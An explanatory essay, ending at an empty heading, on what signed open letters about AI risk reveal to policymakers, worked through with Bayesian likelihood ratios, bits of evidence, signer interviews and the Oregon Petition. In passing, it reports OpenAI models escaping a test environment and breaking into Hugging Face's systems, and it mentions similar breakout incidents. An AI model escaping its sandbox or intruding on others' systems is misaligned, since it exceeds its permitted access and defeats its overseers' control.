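# What expert consensus statements on risk tell policymakers, and how to measure it

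## Signed statements and what it means for them to carry information

A signed statement is a public text on a risk or policy, such as an open letter or petition, that named people endorse. Scientists have long used such statements to warn governments. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed one on nuclear weapons in 1955, and in 2023 many AI researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on the risk of human extinction.

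On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of AI capabilities then growing faster than people can understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. A day later Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the number of signers above 1,200, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

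Suppose an official in a technology ministry had put the chance of that runaway at 10% before reading the statement. The text contains no probability and no new data, so she learns only that these people were willing to sign it. To revise her estimate, she has to decide how much a signature is worth as evidence, much as a doctor with a positive test result has to consider how often that result occurs in sick patients and how often in healthy ones.

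Officials also get expert opinion in other forms. An expert survey puts a questionnaire to a defined group of experts and counts the answers and the non-response. In an assessment report, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, appointed experts review the evidence and state their findings with their confidence in them. A consensus message is a short text telling readers what share of experts agree on a claim, such as the famous "97%" of climate scientists. A signed statement usually has no denominator or confidence level. Readers see who agreed, but learn about dissent only if somebody reports it separately. For example, in October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce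 safety standards* (2026) added that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men, had not signed and that he blames recent security incidents mainly on engineering failures.

### Three things a reader might learn

*Pacing the Frontier* could change the official's opinion about what the signers believe, how large the risk is, or what the signers want done. The official could easily move from one of these questions to another without noticing.

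A signed statement is most directly evidence of what its signers believe. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that even readers who reject the letter's request should take from it that many people inside the companies expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are frightened by this.

Signers can be sincere and wrong, so to estimate the size of the risk, the official also needs some idea of how accurate their beliefs are. Working at an AI company may help someone understand the technology better, but it doesn't obviously make them good at forecasting it.

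The signers' recommendations depend on costs, politics and how much a person minds a given harm, as well as on the danger itself. An official could therefore accept everything the October scientists wrote about the danger and still reject their remedy. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

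Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the *AI 2027* scenario, is a nice example of someone keeping these apart. After *Pacing the Frontier* came out he revised his published probabilities for how the world will handle advanced AI, and, as Mowshowitz reports, he became substantially more optimistic. A warning made him more hopeful! That is perfectly coherent if what he learned was mostly about how many insiders were prepared to act together, and rather little about the danger, which he already took to be large. (He added that other evidence from the previous two months also went into the revision.)

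Some signers have this kind of learning in mind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the text "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. A view is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. The Center for AI Safety gave the same purpose for its 2023 statement. A text can establish common knowledge without changing the official's estimate of the risk.

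### Prior, likelihood ratio, posterior

Belief updating means changing one's probability for a claim in response to evidence. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observed evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so that 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

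posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds that the risk is high, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The official therefore needs to know whether these people would have signed if the risk were high and whether they would have signed if it were low. If they would have signed in both cases, the ratio is 1, and a thousand more signatures from similar people would add no information.

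Forensic scientists disagree about whose likelihood ratio belongs in the formula. Suppose an examiner reports that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if two traces share a source than if they don't. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) argues that a juror shouldn't simply use 1,000, because that number rests on the examiner's own probabilities. She should treat the report as evidence and form her own ratio, comparing how probable it is that this examiner would report 1,000 if the traces share a source with how probable it is if they don't. The paper is a rebuttal to Aitken and Nordgaard, who called using the expert's ratio "an excellent method" for passing information from an expert to a decision maker. Their approach is appealing because the expert knows far more than the juror.

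*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) works through a case in which an examiner, Bert, reports to a recipient, Alice, who at first has seen no data on what his method produces. Her likelihood ratio for his report changes as Bert discloses results from more validation tests, meaning cases where the true answer is known. An official reading *Pacing the Frontier* starts in Alice's position and may have to stay there, because loss of control over AI research has no record of settled cases for scoring the signers. At best, the official can look at how the same people did on related questions.

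### Bits

Likelihood ratios multiply, which makes them awkward to compare, so it helps to measure information in bits, which add. An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits when it happens, so an event of probability one half carries one bit and an event of probability one quarter carries two.

We can measure evidence for a claim in the same unit. The evidence from an event is the number of bits it would carry if the claim were false minus the number it would carry if the claim were true. This difference is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of the claim, two bits quadruple them, and a negative number lowers them.

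How many bits a signature carries depends on what the reader already knew. Hinton and Bengio had both signed the 2023 statement, so an official who had followed the subject would have been fairly sure that they would sign the October 2026 letter too. She would have learned little from their signatures that she had not already taken into account in 2023.

### Ten experts

Suppose, as a simple case, that ten experts each judge whether a risk is high or low. Each judges correctly with probability 0.7, whether the risk is in fact high or low, and signs a statement if and only if they judge it to be high. Seven of them sign.

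If the risk is high, a given expert signs with probability 0.7. If it is low, the expert signs only by mistake, with probability 0.3. One signature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, about 2.3, or 1.22 bits. A missing signature has the ratio 0.3/0.7 and carries the same 1.22 bits in the other direction. Three of the seven signatures cancel against the three refusals and four are left over:

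likelihood ratio = (0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 30

A longer calculation gives the same answer. Exactly seven signatures out of ten occur about 27% of the time if the risk is high and about 0.9% of the time if it is low, a ratio of about 30. The surprisal of this event is 6.8 bits if the risk is low and 1.9 bits if it is high, and the difference is 4.9 bits of evidence for high risk.

The official with a 10% prior starts from odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 30 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, a posterior of about 77%. The same evidence moves a more sceptical colleague from 1% to 23%, and another from 50% to 97%, so the three still disagree, and reasonably.

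Only the margin of four enters the formula. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2002) traces this result to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Given the jurors' competence, the probability that a majority is right depends on the majority minus the minority, and not on the size of the jury or the proportion. Four experts who all sign therefore provide exactly as much evidence as seven signers out of ten, or 502 out of 1,000. The formula is correct, but the model doesn't fit the last case, because a thousand independent experts who are each right 70% of the time would split about 700 to 300 one way or the other, and practically never 502 to 498. An official who saw that split should conclude that the experts are not as described, and discard the 0.7 before calculating anything with it.

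Experts also differ in skill. According to Dietrich, when experts vote independently, each vote should count in proportion to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which moves further from 1 as competence rises. The signature of someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.2 bits, more than the combined weight of two signatures from people who are right 70% of the time. The signature of someone who is right half the time has zero weight.

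### What the example assumes

Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, begin their results on majority voting from two assumptions, that voters choose independently of one another and that all are equally competent. A list of signatures needs more than that. The figure of 77% depends on each of these:

- Everyone was asked. The three experts who didn't sign count as three judgments that the risk is low, which makes sense only if they saw the text and turned it down. On real lists this fails badly. Andrew Trask, whose tally Mowshowitz quotes, matched 1,095 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* against 26,259 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or 4%. Put those numbers through the ten-expert formula and the odds against the risk have almost nine thousand zeros. Nobody should believe that. Most of the other 96% have expressed no judgment at all.
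- The judgments were independent. Ten people who all read one alarming paper and repeat its conclusion amount to something closer to a single opinion. Nolan places the July statement in the wake of a particular event, OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To the extent that this one episode moved everyone, counting heads overstates the evidence.
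- Nobody signed for other reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly endorsed the July statement, so for some of their employees signing may have been the comfortable thing to do. Others may have cared mostly about getting the policy.
- The text said exactly what they judged. In the example a signature means "high" and nothing else. "Real risk" is much looser. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed and wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, signed the same words while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary.

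The official also has to know the 0.7, which the example gives her. If the true figure were 0.6, the same seven signatures would have a ratio of about 5 and raise her probability from 10% to 36%.

### Informing and persuading

Everything so far concerns a statement's informational value, which is how much it should change the beliefs of a reader who reasons correctly about where the signatures came from. Its persuasive effect is how much it actually changes readers' beliefs. Either can be large while the other is small. A statement signed by celebrities might persuade many people while providing almost no evidence, and one signed by seven careful, independent experts might persuade nobody.

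Informational value and persuasive effect can be measured on the same scale. Informational value is calculated from the likelihood ratio, which requires some account of who was asked and why they signed. To measure persuasive effect, researchers randomly assign people to read a statement or not, then compare the two groups' beliefs. Dividing a reader's odds after reading by their odds before gives the likelihood ratio the reader implicitly assigned to the evidence. An official who goes from 10% to 20% after seeing seven signatures out of ten has multiplied her odds by 2.25, or 1.2 bits, as if the whole list were one signature.

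The ten-expert example fixes the experts' competence in advance, but experiments of this sort show that people also learn about the experts themselves. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) reports an experiment on the scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate, with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. Participants who read about the consensus learned about the climate and also came to see climate scientists as more credible, above all as more skilled. That change in perceived credibility accounted for up to about 40% of the message's total effect on belief in human-caused climate change. Two further interventions, aimed at how people see the scientists, raised belief beyond what the consensus information had done.

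Unanimity among independent experts is evidence of skill, not just a means of persuasion. Ten independent experts who are each right 90% of the time will all agree about 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for experts who are each right 60% of the time. But ten people who copy one another will also agree, and a reader who knows only the percentage who agree cannot tell whether they reached their views independently.

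## What a signature reveals about the signer's view

In the ten-expert example, a signature meant only that the expert judged the risk to be high. A real expert deciding whether to sign a letter may also consider how much of the text she believes, what good publishing it might do, who else has signed and what her colleagues will think. Readers see only her decision, so her signature strictly shows only that she preferred signing to not signing. People can sign a letter without agreeing with much of it, as two MIT students found in 2023 when they asked people why they had signed.

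### Why people signed the pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 50,000 people signed it in under two months. Weeks before publication, the institute had approached hundreds of prominent researchers and industry figures, whose names gave the letter much of its credibility.

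For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred of these early signers who had a public address, plus nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because a message from an MIT address would at least reach their inboxes. They asked for a half-hour conversation and offered questionnaires to people with less time. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers.

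Almost none of these people had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, neither expected nor hoped for one, and didn't believe any other signer really expected one. Several doubted a pause was even the right step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Parts of the letter warn of an apocalyptic scenario that a large majority of the contributors did not envision.

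The signatories mostly wanted to get somebody's attention, though they differed on whose. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that a thousand signatures would achieve nothing by themselves but that regulators could achieve something. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates saw from the main names on the list that the letter could have a public impact. Benjamin Rosman, who leads a robotics and AI laboratory in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on balance the sentiment matched his own.

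The signers had different worries. Some feared extinction, but many more talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, or the power of a few companies. The only views they all shared were that AI development was moving too fast and that the market alone shouldn't govern it, which is considerably weaker than the text they had signed.

The sample is small and self-selected. About a quarter of the people approached contributed, and nobody knows whether the rest agreed with the letter more or less than those who took part. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, when signers had some reason to play down their commitment to the most ridiculed parts. Struckman and Kupiec also point out that they heard nothing from experts who shared the letter's caution but refused to sign because of its proposal. The interviews therefore can't be used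 to estimate what share of the 50,000 signers rejected most of the letter. They do establish that some serious, well-informed people deliberately sign texts they largely disagree with.

This matters a lot for the official's arithmetic. Give the ten experts a looser text. Their private judgments are still right 70% of the time, but now an expert who judges the risk to be high signs with probability 0.9, since some people dislike petitions, and one who judges it to be low still signs with probability 0.4, for the publicity or because parts of the text appeal to her. (Both figures are invented, and the interviews can't supply real ones.) The probability that a given expert signs becomes:

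if the risk is high: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

if the risk is low: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

One signature now has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.55, or about 1.36, which is 0.45 bits instead of the strict text's 1.22. Seven signatures and three refusals together give a ratio of about 1.5, which raises the official's probability from 10% to 14%, compared with 77% for the strict text. Even if all ten signed, the ratio would be about 22, less than the 30 from seven out of ten signing the strict text.

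### What the texts commit a signer to

The pause letter combined a description of AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" with a principle about when anyone should build powerful systems and a demand for a six-month stop. This was part of the trouble with it, because a signer can't endorse some sentences and strike out others. When reading any statement, it helps to separate the claims of fact, the probabilities, the claims about priority and the policy demands.

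Claims of fact often reveal little about a signer's view of the danger. Everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* endorsed the claim that leading AI companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research. Someone who thinks the companies are mistaken could endorse that claim too, because it describes only what the companies believe.

These statements rarely give probabilities. The closest the same letter comes is the phrase "real risk." The researchers who wrote in October 2026 made one unhedged forecast, at least as the French news agency AFP quoted them in Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). They warned that future incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure, a claim that events can prove wrong.

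The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 is the purest claim about priority. It places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" and proposes no policy. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signers by email or personal contact. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio, and philosophers, physicists and climate scientists.

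People who sign a policy demand also make a judgment about remedies. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signers want the ban to stay until there is strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signers as different as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and five Nobel laureates.

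*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) differs from the others in who endorses it. Its page displays the logos of about forty organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. An organisation's endorsement records a decision by its leadership, so a teachers' union can support the declaration even if its members have formed no view on how AI might go wrong.

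| Statement | What signing commits a person to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | AI labs are in a dangerous race, and should stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for six months | Which harm worries the signer; whether a pause is realistic |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI belongs among the world's priorities | The probability, the timescale and all policy |
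| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 22 October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | How likely disaster is; who would enforce a ban |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | The organisation supports a set of shared principles for keeping humans in charge of AI | What any individual member believes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | Losing control of fast-moving AI is a real risk, and the US government should support work on tools for pacing it | Whether or when anyone should use the tools |
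| Containment letter, 13 October 2026 | Voluntary commitments are not enough, and an international body should oversee containment standards and a register of incidents | Whether AI threatens anything beyond cybersecurity |

Reuters reported that the signers of the containment letter also want organisations building or testing AI systems capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment standards now, isolating advanced models from outside networks at first. Signing the letter therefore commits a person to more than the view that containment matters.

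The number of signers depends on when someone counts and whom the organisers allow to sign. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* reported more than 300 for the extinction statement on its first day. The superintelligence statement had more than 700 at launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and its own page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Because the list grew about a hundredfold, most of the later names must belong to members of the public. For the containment letter, Reuters counted about 400 researchers from 34 countries. The Spanish agency EFE, in CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026), counted 420, while AFP reported 225 for what appears to be the same letter.

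We know more about the signers of the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, because the list names their employers. A copy from the day of publication has 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 4% of staff overall had signed, a figure Mowshowitz quotes. The shares were 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

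### Specific wording against a broad coalition

Mowshowitz thinks the July letter is about as strong as it could have been while keeping the signers it got. Its drafters asked for preparations but didn't address whether to slow down now. They used the word "pace" rather than "pause" or "shutdown", and they didn't spell out how bad things could get. He would have liked more, but he judged that the word "stop" would have lost many signers and supported leaving it out.

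The signers' names support the claim that more specific wording narrows support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, which asked nothing specific of them. Hardin's long list of notable signers of the 2025 prohibition includes no head of a leading AI company. The pause letter and the prohibition made the heaviest demands and collected the most signatures, but their signers included many people who weren't experts. The trade-off between specific wording and breadth applies when the same group considers different texts.

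Employees sometimes sign specific demands too. In June 2024, as The Hill reported, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies for changes such as an end to agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This concrete demand attracted almost as many signers as the cautious text of July. Employees will apparently sign something specific when a decision is imminent and many others are signing too.

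Signers and readers may understand loose wording differently. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superhuman AI could easily wipe out humanity, objected to the phrase "address emerging risks" in the July letter. He suspected that readers would take it to mean recent incidents of models breaking out of their test environments, while signers could privately mean machines that replicate, build their own industry and crush humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it, arguing that people can support the same next step for different reasons and debate what else is necessary later.

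Seventy signers of *Pacing the Frontier* left comments on the first day, and these show how wide a range of views fits under one text:

- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building smarter-than-human systems without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".
- Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not believe that the current pace was dangerous yet, and wanted the option of slowing down in case it became so.
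- Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes most likely, with a risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously.
- Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.
- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

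Only about 6% of the signers commented, and people with unusual views may be more eager to explain themselves, so the comments indicate the range of views but are a poor guide to the average. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* has a subheading saying that the signatories "don't actually agree with each other".

Journalists can also overstate a text that its drafters had deliberately softened. The headline of Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) attributes to the July signers a request that they had avoided making. Sometimes the signers disagree about what they have signed, even when the wording looks specific. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the superintelligence statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required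 adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The statement contains both the word "prohibition" and conditions for lifting it, so there is some support for both readings in the text.

### The threshold problem

Suppose the official sets all of these motives aside and assumes that everyone signs sincerely. She still can't read a probability off a signature.

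An expert will agree with the 2023 statement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority if she thinks its probability exceeds some threshold. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a probability of 1% corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, easily enough to justify a place beside pandemics. At 50%, the figure is four billion. Experts at 1% and at 50% can both sign sincerely, and the list of names doesn't distinguish them. A signature shows only that the signer's probability is above some minimum, which the reader has to guess.

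Soares made the same complaint about the July letter's opening words, which state that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". He says experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Experts with either estimate could agree with the phrase.

Signing a severe policy demand is weaker evidence of a high risk estimate than one might expect, because it also depends on how much risk the signer thinks justifies the demand. James Koppel, a software researcher who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to develop powerful AI. An anonymous Google employee signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commenting that "even if the risk is very low" people should spend their time understanding AI instead of just building it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*,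 Mowshowitz explained that he signed the 2025 statement because he wanted the risk of everyone dying to be far lower than it is, though not zero, before anyone builds superintelligence. An expert who puts the risk at 50% may still refuse to sign a call for a ban because she thinks nobody could enforce it.

The less likely an expert was to sign a text, the more the official learns about that expert's view from the signature. If 80% of experts would sign, and she knows nothing else about this expert, the signature gives her log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits about the expert's view. If only 5% would sign, it gives her log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits.

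These figures are ceilings on what she can learn. Let *H* be any hypothesis about the expert's view, for instance that he puts the risk above 50%. By Bayes' rule:

P(*H* given signature) = P(signature given *H*) × P(*H*) / P(signature)

Because P(signature | *H*) can't exceed 1, the signature can multiply the probability of *H* by at most 1/P(signature). That limit is 1.25 for the text that 80% would sign and 20 for the text that 5% would sign.

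In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 20 put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 30 at 1%, 30 at 10%, 15 at 30% and 5 at 60%, for an average of 10.8%. If everyone at 1% or above signs a statement that mitigating this risk should be a global priority, the 80 signers average 13.5%. Learning that a randomly chosen expert signed would therefore raise an official's best guess about that expert's probability from 10.8% to 13.5%, and the chance that the expert is one of the five most worried from 5% to 6.25%. If the same 100 experts were instead offered a statement that AI will more likely than not cause human extinction, only five would sign, and the official could infer that each signer's probability is 60%.

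Declining to sign a broad text reveals more than signing it. If 80% of experts would sign, a refusal supplies 2.3 bits of information, about seven times as much as a signature, whereas declining the text that only 5% would sign supplies 0.07 bits. Responses to the broad text average 0.72 bits per expert, and almost two thirds of that comes from refusals, which a signed list leaves out. Occasionally someone reports notable absences. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, and Mowshowitz remarked in 2026 that xAI was conspicuously missing from the July list, which by then did include Meta's chief scientist. If nearly every leading company was willing to sign a mild text, one company's absence is informative, provided that its people had the chance to sign.

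The official can get a more precise idea of one person's view by comparing the statements that person has signed. Hinton and Bengio have signed the claim about priority, the call for a prohibition and the containment letter. Together, these signatures rule out many views that one alone might allow, such as thinking extinction a serious risk but opposing any restriction on building superintelligence. Surveys that ask AI researchers for a number give a precise answer more directly.

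### Vague on purpose

Organisers can fairly reply that they weren't trying to convey probabilities. The Center for AI Safety hoped its one-sentence statement would create common knowledge and make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks from AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

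A public list of signatures can lead people to speak up when private information would not. Suppose a hundred researchers work at rival companies, and each would publicly back a coordinated slowdown only if she expected at least thirty others to do so. Sixty are privately worried, but each of them believes that only ten others are, so nobody speaks. A pollster then runs a confidential survey and tells each researcher the true figure privately. Each now knows that sixty are worried, but she doesn't know that the others know it. The others may still believe the number is ten and stay silent, so she may stay silent too. A public list of sixty names solves this, because everyone can read it and can see that everyone else can read it.

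A short, loose text is better than a precise one for showing researchers that the concern is widespread. Few people would have signed a text that insisted on a 30% figure and a particular treaty, and the researchers would have been as isolated as before. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the various labs see that all the others "also think we need to slow this down".

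Readers can infer too much from a signature. Hadfield and Sawyer signed the text but did not think anyone needed to slow down now, and another signer, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name viemccoy, wrote that they were "not in favor of stopping". The list showed agreement that governments should have tools for pacing AI in case they need them. Readers who conclude that a thousand insiders want a slowdown are mistaken, and a company that counted on that support might find fewer allies than it expected.

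Anonymous signatures have a related weakness. They add to the total and may well be sincere, but an OpenAI researcher who sees "Anonymous" next to her employer's name still doesn't know which colleagues she could talk to.

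## How many were asked, and who signs

Seven signatures from ten experts took the official from 10% to 77%. Suppose she then learns that the organisers had shown the text to thirty experts, that all thirty considered it, and that only those seven signed. The names are the same, but there are now 23 refusals, which outnumber the signatures by 16:

likelihood ratio = (0.3/0.7)¹⁶ ≈ 1/770,000

Her probability that the risk is high falls from 10% to about one in seven million. These experts mistake a low risk for a high one 30% of the time, so if the risk were low, about nine out of thirty would sign by mistake, and seven signatures would be unsurprising.

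The signatory pool is everyone whom the organisers asked to sign or who could have signed. In the table below, the number of signatures stays at seven and only the number of experts who considered the text changes.

| Experts who considered the text | Refusals | Likelihood ratio for high risk | Official's probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 377 | 98% |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 77% |
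| 14 | 7 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 13 | 1/161 | 0.07% |
| 30 | 23 | 1/770,000 | one in seven million |

A reader who sees only the seven names could be in any of these rows.

### What silence means

The table counts every missing signature as a judgment that the risk is low, but most people missing from real lists never made that judgment. Many never see the text, and others avoid petitions in general. In Marginal Revolution's *Economists' petitions*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he had signed petitions once or twice but didn't like doing it, partly because he didn't understand "the game I am playing in doing so". Some people agree with a text but fear how an employer or colleague would react, which is presumably why 267 signers of the July 2026 employee letter withheld their names.

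We can put all of this into one number, *a*, the probability that an expert who judges the risk to be high actually signs. In the table *a* is 1. A signature keeps the same likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 whatever *a* is, because *a* cancels. Silence has the ratio (1 − 0.7*a*)/(1 − 0.3*a*), which is 0.43 when *a* is 1 and 0.96 when *a* is 0.1. Seven signatures from a pool of thirty then have these likelihood ratios:

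- 1/770,000 if everyone who judges the risk to be high signs
- 0.8 if half of them do
- about 140 if a tenth of them do

The last figure favours high risk because seven signatures is a surprisingly large number if only a tenth of the worried experts ever sign. Thirty experts should then produce about two signatures when the risk is high and one when it is low. An official who has no idea what *a* is, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gets a ratio of about 0.6. That lowers her probability of high risk from 10% to 6%, so she learns almost nothing from the list.

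### The Oregon Petition

With a large enough pool, an organiser can fill a list for nearly any claim. In 2020 thousands of scientists signed the Great Barrington Declaration on Covid-19 policy, and thousands of others signed the John Snow Memorandum against it. An older, notorious example is the Oregon Petition, which Arthur Robinson, a chemist who runs the small Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, launched in 1998 and relaunched in 2007. Its signers urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and declared that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these emissions were causing catastrophic heating or would do so in the foreseeable future. By October 2016, according to Snopes, the list had 31,487 names, of whom 9,029 had PhDs and 12,715 had a bachelor's degree or its equivalent.

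A bachelor's degree was enough to sign the OISM petition, and the eligible fields included forestry, food science, medicine, computer science and mechanical engineering. Using US Department of Education figures, the blog Scholars and Rogues (2009) counted 10.6 million graduates since the 1970–71 school year who met these rules. The signers were about 0.3% of them. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* gives figures between 0.25% and 0.29%. The shares were larger in the relevant fields, but still small. Scholars and Rogues compared the list's 341 meteorologists with the 14,000 members of the American Meteorological Society (2.4%), and its 152 atmospheric scientists with the 7,200 members of the American Geophysical Union who worked mainly in that field (2.1%). The list contained 39 climatologists.

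The 0.3% figure doesn't mean that the other 99.7% disagreed. Nobody knows how many of the 10.6 million ever heard of the petition, and some had surely died. One Skeptical Science reader objected that choosing the largest possible denominator is almost as bad as boasting about 32,000 signatures. He was right that the signatures should be compared with the number of people who received the text.

Robinson knew how many people he had asked by mail but wouldn't disclose the number. According to a Nature report that another reader quotes in the same discussion, the journal asked him in 1998 how many copies he had sent. "We're not willing to have our opponents attack us with that number," he replied, adding that the response was outstanding for direct mail. Whittenberger's *Misleading by Petition* describes three ways of gathering signatures in the later round. Robinson wrote to a sample of people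 on the mailing list of a directory of American scientists, he arranged for recipients to pass packets on to colleagues, and anyone else could request a packet through the website. So even Robinson may not have known how many people had considered the text by 2008.

Checks on the names were weak. In the spring of 1998, when the list had about 15,000 signatures, environmental groups found a "Perry S. Mason" on it and a "Dr. Geri Halliwell", the name of one of the Spice Girls. The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998) reported that Robinson acknowledged making little attempt to verify credentials. Ten years later, the petition's website mentioned checks of identity and credentials but did not describe them. Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* reported that nobody had confirmed the signers' training or asked whether they still worked in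 their fields.

The fakes were probably a small part of the total, and a check of the real signers was more useful. In 2001 Scientific American drew a random sample of 30 from the roughly 1,400 signers who claimed a PhD in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it, three didn't remember it, five never answered and one had died. Only one of the eleven was an active climate researcher. The magazine roughly extrapolated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition, which it called a respectable number but a small fraction of the field.

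An official should have learned very little from Robinson's 31,000 signatures about how many of the 10.6 million graduates agreed with him. He could reach that total if 60% agreed and about one in 200 of them returned a card, or if only 10% agreed and one in 34 of them did. A determined organiser with a mailing list and several years could get either response rate.

A bare count of names can support one of Robinson's claims. He said he wanted to show that the science was not settled and that there was no overwhelming consensus. If "consensus" means unanimity, thousands of real names show there was none. Whittenberger grants this but calls it trivial, since everyone already knew that some people with science degrees disagreed. Robinson also argued that if American scientists had any consensus at all, it was against human-caused warming, but he needed a percentage to support that.

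### Economists who sign on one side

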